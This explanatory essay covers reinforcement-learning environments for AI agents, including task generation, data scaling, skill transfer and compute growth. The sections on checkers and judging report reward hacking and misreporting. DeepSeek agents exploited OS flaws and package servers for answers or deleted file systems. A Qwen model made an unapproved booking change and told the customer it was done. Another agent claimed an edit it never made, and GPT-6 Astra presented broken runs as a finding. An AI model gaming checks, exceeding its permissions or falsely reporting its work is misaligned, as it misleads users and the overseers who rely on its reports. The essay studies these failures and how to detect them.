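DeepSeek lists 85,267 tasks in total. If each update used 64 of them, as in Together AI's run, one pass through the list would last about 1,330 updates. Tan and colleagues found that mathematics models could train on the same problems up to 25 times without much harm. If agents can do the same, the list would last for about 33,000 updates, more than four times as many as in ScaleRL's longest run. Larger batches would use up the tasks faster, and easy tasks become less useful as an agent improves. Even so, a developer with this many tasks is more likely to run short of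 hard or unfamiliar ones than of tasks in general.

### Can a thousand agents practice on the same website?

Coding tasks are replayable, since a developer can copy a repository a thousand times and let a thousand agents work on the copies at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) that this matters as much as being able to check the result. His example is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and programs as a person would. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy, yet agents have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding. A thousand agents can't practice the checkout on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect and block them.

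Patel allows for other causes, such as a lack of good visual data in pretraining and the many tokens video uses. He also expects the obstacle to shrink once AI can build accurate copies of websites. He is more pessimistic about winning a court case, running a profitable business or getting a candidate elected. One attempt can take months or years in the real world, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with small changes to see which decision mattered.

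Developers were already buying copies when Patel wrote. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had bought hundreds to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, very little for a company with billions to spend on compute. Accuracy is a bigger problem than price. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to produce buggy copies that are useless for training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) adds that generated environments are often too tidy, so agents trained in them aren't prepared for the faults of real software.

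Recent experiments support Patel's expectation that copies of software will help. *MintAct* (2026) generates substitutes for phone and desktop software, because every rollout on the real software occupies a live page, an emulator or a virtual machine. It trains an agent in these substitutes with RL, then tests the agent on 300 tasks held back from training.

Microsoft has measured the benefit of such practice for agents that handle business records. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking, a change that requires a manager's approval under company policy. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 RL updates on tasks outside the benchmark, it left the booking alone in all 20. Across the benchmark's 507 tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. This standard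 is strict, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would pass all 20 attempts only 36% of the time. The trained model still failed at least once on 79% of the tasks.

These environments also include a customer who answers questions. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, a language model plays the customer from a fixed description and cannot see the company's records or the checks. A developer can therefore rerun a conversation as well as a website. However, simulating a customer who wants to change a booking is very different from simulating a jury or an electorate, and a developer would need real outcomes to find out whether a simulation of either was any good.

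For ordinary software, the lack of replayability seems to be an engineering problem that is getting easier to solve. It remains a barrier for tasks whose results depend on how a market or a large number of people respond over months. Patel also asks whether skills learned in replayable environments carry over to such work, which is a separate question.

### How a model builds its own training tasks

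DeepSeek generated the general tasks for V3.2 with an agent that works in a sealed container:

- The agent receives a category, such as travel planning, and fills a database with relevant information from the web.
- It writes the tools for the task, such as a function that lists all the hotels in a city.
- It writes a simple task, a program that solves it using only those tools, and a second program that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent revises the programs until it passes.
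- It then makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total; other rules apply to cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that satisfies every rule takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan.

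DeepSeek then attempted each task up to 100 times and kept those with at least one success. The tasks were not too easy, since on a sample of 50, the experimental version of V3.2 succeeded 12% of the time and the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had extended this approach to coding by September 2026. One agent chooses a starting point in a public repository and designs the task and its tests. Another builds the container and removes anything that could give away the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspecting agent reviews their attempts to find faulty tests and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

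Developers can also create tasks by breaking working software. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that plants bugs in existing code and writes matching problem reports. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes one that reuses environments that have already passed inspection, by injecting faults or setting new tasks in them. This avoids most of the waste in collecting real fixes. SemiAnalysis describes a public pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%.

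Another shortcut is to have a language model simulate each tool's responses instead of running real software. *SynthTools* (2025) produced 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks this way. But *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that simulated tools often return made-up facts, give contradictory responses and fail to reflect earlier changes. For example, a file that the agent deleted may reappear later.

Tasks are cheap to generate. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods of generating environments for terminal agents, and each used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assume, each environment costs about 40 cents.

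Many generated environments aren't usable, though. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) filtered a public pool of 14,399 generated terminal environments, first using GPT-5.4 to look for flaws and then keeping only the tasks that a capable agent solved within a set budget. About 3,500 (24%) passed both filters. Discarding three quarters of a pool roughly quadruples the price of each usable environment, but that is still hundreds of times cheaper than making a task by hand.

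Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would turn away from cheap generated tasks, but DeepSeek relied on them to train V4.1-Flash. It used standard training algorithms and attributes essentially all the improvement from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of its generated data and environments. This is DeepSeek's own judgment, but the company would have more to gain from claiming a new algorithm. The prediction may hold better for the American labs that buy from Mechanize and its competitors.

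### New environments or more attempts?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy new environments, write new tasks for the ones it has, or run more attempts at existing tasks. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied each of these while holding the other two constant. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, software repair, websites and apps. They measured loss as −log(success rate) and fitted

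L = L∞ + K · D^(−α)

*D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, *L∞* is the loss that would remain however large *D* became, and *K* is a constant. Each doubling of *D* helps more when the exponent α is larger.

| What doubles | Exponent α | Cut in the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of the same one, with different tools or interfaces | 0.28 | 18% |
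| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

Suppose an agent succeeds 27% of the time, which is a loss of 1.3, and 1.0 of this loss is removable. Doubling the number of repositories would raise its success rate to about 35%, while doubling the attempts would raise it to 29%.

In the software experiments, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and changed only their variety. Models trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of the tasks in unfamiliar repositories, while models trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. The benefit of adding tasks also depended on variety, and with few environments there was almost none.

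He and colleagues then used their formulas to divide a training budget for a 14-billion-parameter model. The model reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for one that used nearly all the budget for extra attempts. That is a weak baseline, since few developers would keep the number of environments and tasks small and fixed. The budget was also under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact exponents because it held in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject they tried.

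He and colleagues estimate that new repositories and apps are the best purchase only if they cost less than about $40 each. A real repository with a working checker probably costs more than that, so generated tasks, at about 20 cents each, may be the better buy.

Generated environments can replace most of the real ones. He and colleagues held the total constant and raised the generated share until performance fell 5% below that of training on real data alone. That share was about 90% for environments, 77% for tasks and 58% for recorded attempts. The researchers suggest that generated environments stay close to reality because they have to run as programs, whereas attempts sampled from the model reproduce its tendencies.

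Nvidia also got better results from varied environments when training larger models. Training on all 21 of its environments at once gave steady gains, while training on only one made the model much worse on other benchmarks.

### Using the same tasks again

The low exponent that He and colleagues found for attempts shows that an agent soon learns most of what it can from a familiar task, but not that reusing the task is harmful. The only clear evidence that many passes cause harm comes from mathematics, where Tan and colleagues' model overfitted at 100 repetitions.

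Reusing a task to train a new model is safer than reusing it on the same model, because the new model hasn't trained on it. SemiAnalysis reports that labs keep copies of websites for future models. A task that one model never solves may also become useful for a later model, or for the same model after more training.

More passes over a task give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the checker. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to find a way to get credit without doing the work. The chance of this happening at least once is 0.6% in one pass of 64 attempts and 15% over 25 passes. DeepSeek therefore inspects the attempts again whenever it uses a task in a new run.

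### When a checker passes the wrong answer

Running the tests on the official fix shows that a coding task has a solution, but not that the tests reject wrong solutions or accept correct ones that differ from the official fix.

Wrongly rejecting good work mostly slows training, unless the tests consistently reject one kind of solution. Wrongly accepting bad work is worse, particularly on hard tasks. If an agent solves a task 2% of the time and the checker also passes 2% of the failed attempts, nearly half of the rewarded attempts are wrong (0.0196 out of 0.0396). If the agent solves the task half the time, only about 2% of the attempts rewarded by the same checker are wrong.

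A filter that keeps any task with at least one success can make this problem worse. If a task is impossible but its checker wrongly passes 1% of attempts, the task has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts. It then looks hard but useful, although every reward is for a wrong answer. Unless someone inspects the successes, the filter will keep some of the tasks that most need removing.

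Agents also find ways to cheat that test designers did not anticipate. DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during RL for V4.1-Flash. Some exploited recently published security flaws in the operating system and obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages. Others deleted essential files or the whole file system, apparently by accident. DeepSeek responded by tightening limits on each container's permissions and network access, and it counts a crashed environment as a failed attempt.

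The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking more consistently than any other quality of a good task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Making a checker hard to exploit takes many rounds of revision, which is one reason handmade tasks cost so much.

### What happens if training continues

RL strengthens whatever earns reward, so a rare exploit can take over. Suppose an agent works honestly in 99% of its attempts and passes 20% of those, while in the other 1% it uses a trick that always passes but solves nothing. As a simplification, assume each round of training scales each strategy's share of attempts in proportion to its pass rate.

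| Round | Attempts using the trick | Pass rate according to the checker | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

The training run looks very successful if you look only at the checker's pass rate. After two rounds, the pass rate has risen by 15 points and the real success rate has fallen by only 4 points, a drop that a small test might miss. By the fourth round, the agent has almost stopped doing the task.

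In real training, honest attempts also improve, so the trick spreads more slowly. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time from the start, the trick would take about 21 rounds to reach half of all attempts, instead of three. A flawed checker is therefore most dangerous on tasks at the limit of an agent's ability, which are the tasks developers most want to train on. More RL compute makes the damage worse because it gives the agent more attempts to find the trick and more updates to reinforce it.

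A separate check of the same work can reveal the problem. The ThinkingBox checker examines the records an agent leaves behind, whatever the agent told the customer. In the hotel example, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveler everything was done. Anyone who read only the conversation would probably have passed the work. In another case, an agent claimed to have added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking stayed empty.

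### Rubrics and judging models

To grade work whose quality no program can check, such as a market report, developers use a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a language model that judges how well the work meets them. People write most rubrics, according to SemiAnalysis, though some companies are trying to have models write them from reliable documents.

DeepSeek combined rubrics with exact answers to train V3.2's search skills. Agents wrote questions about obscure subjects, and a checking agent kept only those for which it found the reference answer correct and every answer from other agents wrong. DeepSeek then added more ordinary requests, for which a judging model scored the responses against rubrics. Grading against exact answers penalizes factual errors that a judge might miss, while the rubrics reward usefulness, which an exact answer can't measure.

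*QUEST* (2026) applied tree-structured rubrics to longer research reports. Its 35-billion-parameter agent had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks. This suggests that a recipe with rubrics can work, but the training also included additional pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the rubric-based tasks contributed during RL.

A judge's random errors largely average out over many attempts, but a consistent preference doesn't, and GRPO can magnify it. Suppose eight reports are equally good, and a judge gives 0.8 to the four long ones and 0.7 to the four short ones. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.75, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.05, so the long reports get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. If four of eight attempts had passed a test and four had failed, the advantages would also be +1 and −1, so the model is pushed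 toward length as strongly as it would be toward correctness.

A developer can easily overlook such a preference if the same judge also measures progress. *MintAct* uses one language model both to reward the agent during training and to grade it on new tasks. Testing on new tasks shows that the agent hasn't just memorized the old ones. But if the judge accepts half-completed forms, the agent can learn to leave forms unfinished, and its scores will rise in both training and testing. Using a different judge, having people grade a sample, or checking the saved records would be a better test.

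Judging models are safer for inspecting tasks before training, as GPT-5.4 did with the terminal environments. It made its mistakes only once, so the agent in training could not learn to exploit them. That protection weakens when the task builder is also being trained. DeepSeek rewards its model for building correct tasks, so the model could learn to build tasks that only look correct to the inspector. Having several agents attempt each task helps somewhat, because their attempts can expose faults that the inspector would miss by examining the task alone.

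## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Skills learned on checkable tasks carry over unevenly to other work. In one comparison, small agents gained 40 to 50 percentage points in the environment where they trained and about 3 points in unfamiliar ones. But a larger agent trained only on office tasks also got better at repairing software. There is much less evidence that this training teaches the judgment needed for research or business work, where the best models still fall short of professionals.

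### A bet on variety

The largest labs are betting that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over broadly to other work. As Patel describes the bet, a model trained on millions of these tasks in thousands of environments will learn to work on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. It could then learn the details of a particular job while doing it, so developers wouldn't need a training environment for every occupation.

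In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how far progress in those areas spills over into others. Rapid progress requires automatic grading in many areas, substantial spillover, or both. With good training environments for accounting and law, for example, models could improve at both even if skills learned from coding didn't carry over. Toner guesses that automatic grading will reach only a small share of useful work, but that models will then need just hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples for each further field. She is unsure how broad a field can be. "Manage an online business" might be one field, or each task within it might need its own training.

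Transfer can mean several things. Suppose an agent has practiced only on software repairs that take a few hours:

- If it can also reconcile a company's accounts, its skills have carried over to a new domain.
- If it can spend three months rebuilding the whole program, they have carried over from short tasks to long ones.
- If it can decide which program the company should build, they have carried over from clear tasks to work that needs judgment, where no test suite exists and experts may disagree.

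An agent could do well at any one of these and badly at the others. Most experiments test only new domains.

### From mathematics to logic puzzles

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment on questions with single answers, reported in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, tracing what a program does without running it, and questions about tables. They trained separate 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on each domain, then tested every model on all six.

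Models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when trained in other domains, but they improved much at logic, program tracing and tables only when trained on the same kind of problem. Even in mathematics and coding, training in other domains helped less on hard tests than on easy ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference, because the base models were trained on far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles. If so, much of what looks like transfer is reinforcement learning (RL) bringing out skills the model already had. A field that pretraining covers poorly would then need its own RL tasks.

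They also trained a model called Guru on a larger set of problems from all six domains and compared it with two models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. All three started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Logic (Zebra Puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 89.8 | 84.3 | 0.5 |
| SimpleRL | 89.6 | 81.3 | 1.2 |
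| Guru | 86.0 | 90.9 | 45.2 |

Guru scored a few points lower in mathematics but at least 44 points higher on the puzzles, which the other models could barely do. However, Guru's training had included such puzzles, so the table shows that training on varied tasks teaches varied skills, but not that those skills carry over to new kinds of tasks.

Two tests outside the six domains bear more directly on the labs' bet. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, Guru scored 55.5 and SimpleRL 55.3. On LiveBench, a mixed set of questions, Guru led the better of its two rivals by 5.5 points. Among 7-billion-parameter models, however, a rival trained mostly on science and mathematics beat Guru on both tests. Training on six domains therefore gave at most a modest advantage on unfamiliar work, though six is far fewer than the thousands of environments the labs have in mind.

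Transfer also depends on which tasks within a domain are used for training. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model mainly on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on the AIME competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval's simple coding problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers who pick the hardest tasks their model can learn from may therefore lose some transfer.

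### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent in a new environment must handle new commands and new kinds of feedback as well as a new subject. Few public environments exist for testing this, so researchers usually train an agent in one and test it in the rest, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) does.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on two Qwen2.5 models, each in one of five text-based environments, and tested them in all five. The table shows how many percentage points each agent's score changed in its training environment and, on average, in the other four.

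| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, others | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions by search | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
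| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

On average, an agent improved 12 to 15 times as much in the environment where it trained as it did in others. That ratio probably understates transfer, because much of the gain in the training environment may come from learning its particular commands, which are useless elsewhere.

Individual results also varied widely around these averages. Training on search raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training on the grid lowered it to 10.3%. Shopping and searching both involve writing queries and reading results. The grid environment gives the agent a list of valid moves at every step, and an agent used to choosing from a list may do badly without one. Xi and colleagues also find that transfer depends on how much the background knowledge and the interface change.

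Agents trained in several environments one after another learned each new one with little loss of earlier skills, and training on a mixture of environments gave good results in all of them. Weak transfer therefore matters less where a developer can add another environment.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, reports a more encouraging result. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars. None involved software engineering, yet the model's success rate on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points, from 20.5% to 26.3% (scores from the group's later paper, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, 2026).

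That is a substantial gain. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, RL on actual software tasks added 3.1 to 8.5 points on the same benchmark, depending on the method. The comparison is rough because the models and starting scores differ, but it suggests that some of what an agent learns from coding practice isn't specific to code.

Ritchie and colleagues compared the model's attempts from before and after training to look for the cause. The trained model reread less of what it had already seen and wrote shorter fixes that were closer to the official ones. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. These are good habits in any job, but a model that already has them would presumably gain less from the same training, so the result may not hold for the strongest agents.

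The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the office tasks mattered. Ritchie and colleagues credit the tasks' length and structure, but they didn't train a comparison group on short office tasks, and they call the causal link a hypothesis.

Xiaomi reports in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that large-scale RL on coding agents also improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Nvidia, by contrast, found that training on just one of its environments made a model much worse on other benchmarks. Coding tasks may be varied enough to avoid that problem.

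Developers could also reduce the problem of unfamiliar interfaces by using one interface for everything. An agent that can use a computer, for example, already knows the interface for much office work. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) trains models on general tasks inside a sandboxed computer, where they must search for the material they need, and reports that this improves generalization.

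### From short tasks to long ones

Some long tasks are chains of short ones where each step needs only the result of the step before. Skill at short tasks should carry over to these almost automatically. In the earlier worked example, halving the per-step error rate raised the success rate on a 500-step task from 0.7% to 8%.

Other long tasks require the agent to keep track of many findings and connect them. Ritchie and colleagues describe an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions. While collecting data, it finds that automated accounts generate most of the activity on one tool. Later it compares tools by human logins alone, so that tool looks idle even though it is heavily used. Each step seems reasonable, but the agent has lost track of its earlier finding. Short tasks give it little practice at avoiding this mistake.

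Experiments suggest that training on easy tasks can also improve performance on hard ones. When Xi and colleagues trained their larger model only on easy shopping tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. On search questions, easy training raised the score on hard questions from 10.4% to 21.1%, while training on hard questions raised it to 27.0%. However, they judged difficulty by how often the untrained model succeeded, not by task length, and limited every test to 20 turns. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* cites another result from Surge AI's researchers, in which training on single requests improved how well a model remembered instructions over a whole conversation by 22.1 points, though a conversation is still much shorter than a week of work.

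Other evidence suggests that skills carry over less well. In *OMEGA*, models that had learned separate mathematical skills rarely combined them. Patel also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. A long task also doesn't always require a long context, since an agent can summarize its progress as it works.

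METR's time horizons have kept doubling, but developers have made their training tasks longer over the same period. Agents may be better at day-long tasks, but we can't tell from the trend whether that is because skills carried over from shorter tasks or because agents have now practiced day-long ones.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Work that needs judgment is the hardest to test because someone has to grade it. Epoch AI tested such work by giving models tasks from its staff's work and grading the results by hand against its standard for employees. Hong reported that in the November 2026 round, none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

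*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% in the October round. It explains that the scores measure how much of the grading rubric a model satisfied, not how much of the job it could take over. Epoch AI could hand over the task only to a model that scored 100%. At 65%, a manager would reject the work or send it back, and someone would have to find and fix every mistake. The models may also have earned their points on the easier parts of the rubric.

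In November, the models showed poor judgment at several stages of research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer produced a clean and simple one.

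These failures are roughly what one would expect from agents trained mostly on checkable tasks. A failing test usually reveals a bug in a program, but a badly designed experiment can still produce a neat table of results, so the agent has to notice the flaw itself. METR also found that agents trail experts when feedback is slow or unclear. However, these evaluations don't show that a lack of transfer causes the failures, because the models' training isn't public and none of the evaluations compares a model before and after RL.

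The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index but differ by 17 points on staff work, so models with equal benchmark scores can have very different abilities at real jobs. The two models must differ in something other than the skills that benchmarks measure, possibly pretraining. Anthropic improved its pretraining between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and the score on staff work rose from 65% to 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a fast rise for work that is supposedly hard to improve through training.

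The test is also small. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a 50-point change on one task would move an unweighted average by 4.5 points. Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed basic chart-making, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. So the finding that no model met the standard on any task doesn't mean that models can't do any of Epoch AI's work.

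### Learning after release

Patel doubts that more practice before release can close gaps like these. Developers can't replay events in fields such as business and politics, where feedback is scarce and slow, so a model would have to learn from a handful of results, as people do. But Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training a millionth as efficiently as humans do.

He also argues that the most useful information appears only once people use the model. No training environment contains an organization's habits, its unwritten rules or the mistakes the agent keeps making there. He estimates that labs use 30% to 50% of their compute to run models for customers, which does almost nothing to improve the models.

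Some products learn from use. Cursor's autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day and trains on which of its suggested edits programmers accept. But its users all teach it the same skill. Learning how one company works is harder, because a single customer produces far too little data for ordinary training.

Patel thinks RL on checkable tasks is useful because it makes agents competent enough to start real work, from which they could then learn. He imagines that by the end of 2027, an agent might work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the week's lessons into the model's weights, perhaps through on-policy self-distillation. That method still needs work, since it lowered scores on new programming problems in Adhinarta and colleagues' tests. Patel also suggests that a model could build a simulation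 of its workplace and practice there, which he considers more speculative.

### Would a long memory be enough?

Optimists, as Patel describes their argument, reply that the weights may not need to change at all. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but a model could keep a record of those six months in its context and consult it when needed. Models learn quickly from what is in their context, and RL has been making them better at this. Slow learning during training would then matter less, because billions of sessions use what the model learned.

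Memory is one obstacle. Patel calculates that Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes per token of context, so a million tokens take 320 gigabytes. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so six months of 40-hour weeks on video would take roughly a billion tokens and 330 terabytes. Text takes much less space, and newer designs compress what they store, so this is an engineering problem rather than a firm limit.

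Agents can also write notes for themselves, but Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to having a student try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. The comparison works for skills that take practice, but it is less convincing for much of what an office worker learns in the first six months, such as whom to ask about invoices, because that is easy to write down.

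Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to an earlier essay by Patel. He argued that people learn on the job largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. An agent could do the same, he said, using comments from colleagues and its own assessment of the results. In his view, current models do this worse than people because they are worse at judging their own work in a way that holds up under training, and because they learn less from each experience. He considers both differences of degree, and expects developers to make up for slow learning with more compute, more environments and lessons that every copy of a model can share.

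Epoch AI's results are relevant to the first weakness because a model that prefers its own output to better human work would reward itself for the wrong things, and RL would reinforce them. On learning more from each experience, Greenblatt conceded that there was little public evidence of better RL algorithms, though he thought companies had probably made progress in private. He also argued that on many useful tasks, agents' poor general ability held them back more than their inability to learn on the job. If he is right, ordinary training could bring large gains before that inability becomes the main limit.

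### Experiments that could settle the dispute

If the labs' bet is right, more variety in training will keep improving performance on work unlike the training tasks. A developer could test this by training copies of one base model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of work, with the same total compute, and testing them all on kinds none had practiced. If scores on unrelated work leveled off while scores on the trained kinds kept rising, Patel's doubts would look justified. In an experiment by He and colleagues, agents trained on more varied repositories did better in unfamiliar ones, but every task was software repair.

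To test transfer to longer tasks, the developer could train a model only on tasks that take an expert an hour or less, then measure its success on tasks that take a day or a week. To test transfer to judgment, Epoch AI's graders could blindly score the same model's work before and after a large increase in RL on checkable tasks. A 17-point rise would be much better evidence of transfer than the gap between two companies' models.

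Testing whether agents can learn on the job would take a longer trial. Three copies of an agent could do the same job as newly hired people for six months. One copy would keep its weights fixed and rely on a long context and notes, another would update its weights through RL on feedback from colleagues and its own assessments, and the third would start over every week. If the copy with fixed weights improved as fast as the new employees, a long context would be enough for that job. If it stalled while the RL copy kept improving, that would favor Greenblatt's view. If both stalled while the people kept learning, Patel would be right that current methods need too much data. The agents would have to get feedback as rarely as the employees do, since hourly grades would turn the job into another training environment.

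## Why might progress slow after the late 2020s?

Progress might slow because agents have benefited from two kinds of growth that can't continue. The compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) could grow much faster than total compute while RL was a small part of training, but the largest labs have probably used up most of the room for that faster growth. The labs' total compute has also grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and this can continue only until the labs use most of the chips. On plausible figures, a single lab growing at OpenAI's recent pace would need half the world's supply sometime between 2028 and 2031. Once compute grows more slowly, capabilities would probably improve more slowly too, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to compensate.

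### A catch-up that happens once

RL compute can grow faster than a lab's total training compute only while RL's share of the total is rising. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and RL's share rises from 1% to 50% in one year. RL compute then grows 4 × 50 = 200-fold. If the share stays at 50% the next year, RL compute grows only fourfold. Even if the lab stopped pretraining entirely, the share could at most double from there.

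Labs that already use as much compute for RL as for pretraining can't repeat the rapid increase in RL compute between o1 and o3. They could still move compute from experiments into a final training run, since final runs use only a minority of research compute. That would also work only once, and it would leave less compute for finding better methods.

After that, RL can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute, unless the lab learns to get more from each unit of compute. The pace of these efficiency gains is hard to forecast. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. If so, slower growth in compute would slow the efficiency gains as well.

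### Chips and power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing speed. Chip makers had sold about 20 million of these by the end of 2025. Because installation takes months, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of those running. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world total. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses.

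A leading lab can increase its compute both by getting its usual share of new chips and by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

Chip output depends largely on what the big cloud companies spend. Their investment has been growing about 70% a year, and chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. At those rates, the computing capacity added each year is about 2.2 times (1.7 × 1.3) what was added the year before. Epoch AI suggests two- to threefold annual growth.

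Data centers also need electricity. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) The company forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, somewhat slower than the earlier tripling. More efficient chips would let the company's computing power grow faster than its electricity capacity.

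There are already signs that AI compute is scarce. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, which gives Anthropic more compute but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

### When would one lab need half the world's chips?

If a lab starts with a share *s* of the world's AI compute, its share after *t* years is

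s × (lab's yearly growth / world's yearly growth)^t

Suppose OpenAI has 10% of the world's compute in May 2026, the low end of the range for the end of 2025. If its compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share rises by a factor of 4/2.5 = 1.6 each year. It reaches 16% after one year, 26% after two and 41% after three. It passes 50% after about 3.4 years, near the end of 2029.

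The fourfold growth is an assumption, and the date depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| World's compute grows each year | Share in May 2026: 10% | Share in May 2026: 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | September 2028 | February 2028 |
| 2.5 times | October 2029 | December 2028 |
| 3 times | December 2031 | July 2030 |

Two labs can't both have more than half, although 50% is not a special threshold. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. If four or five labs grow this fast, they will have to stop gaining share sooner.

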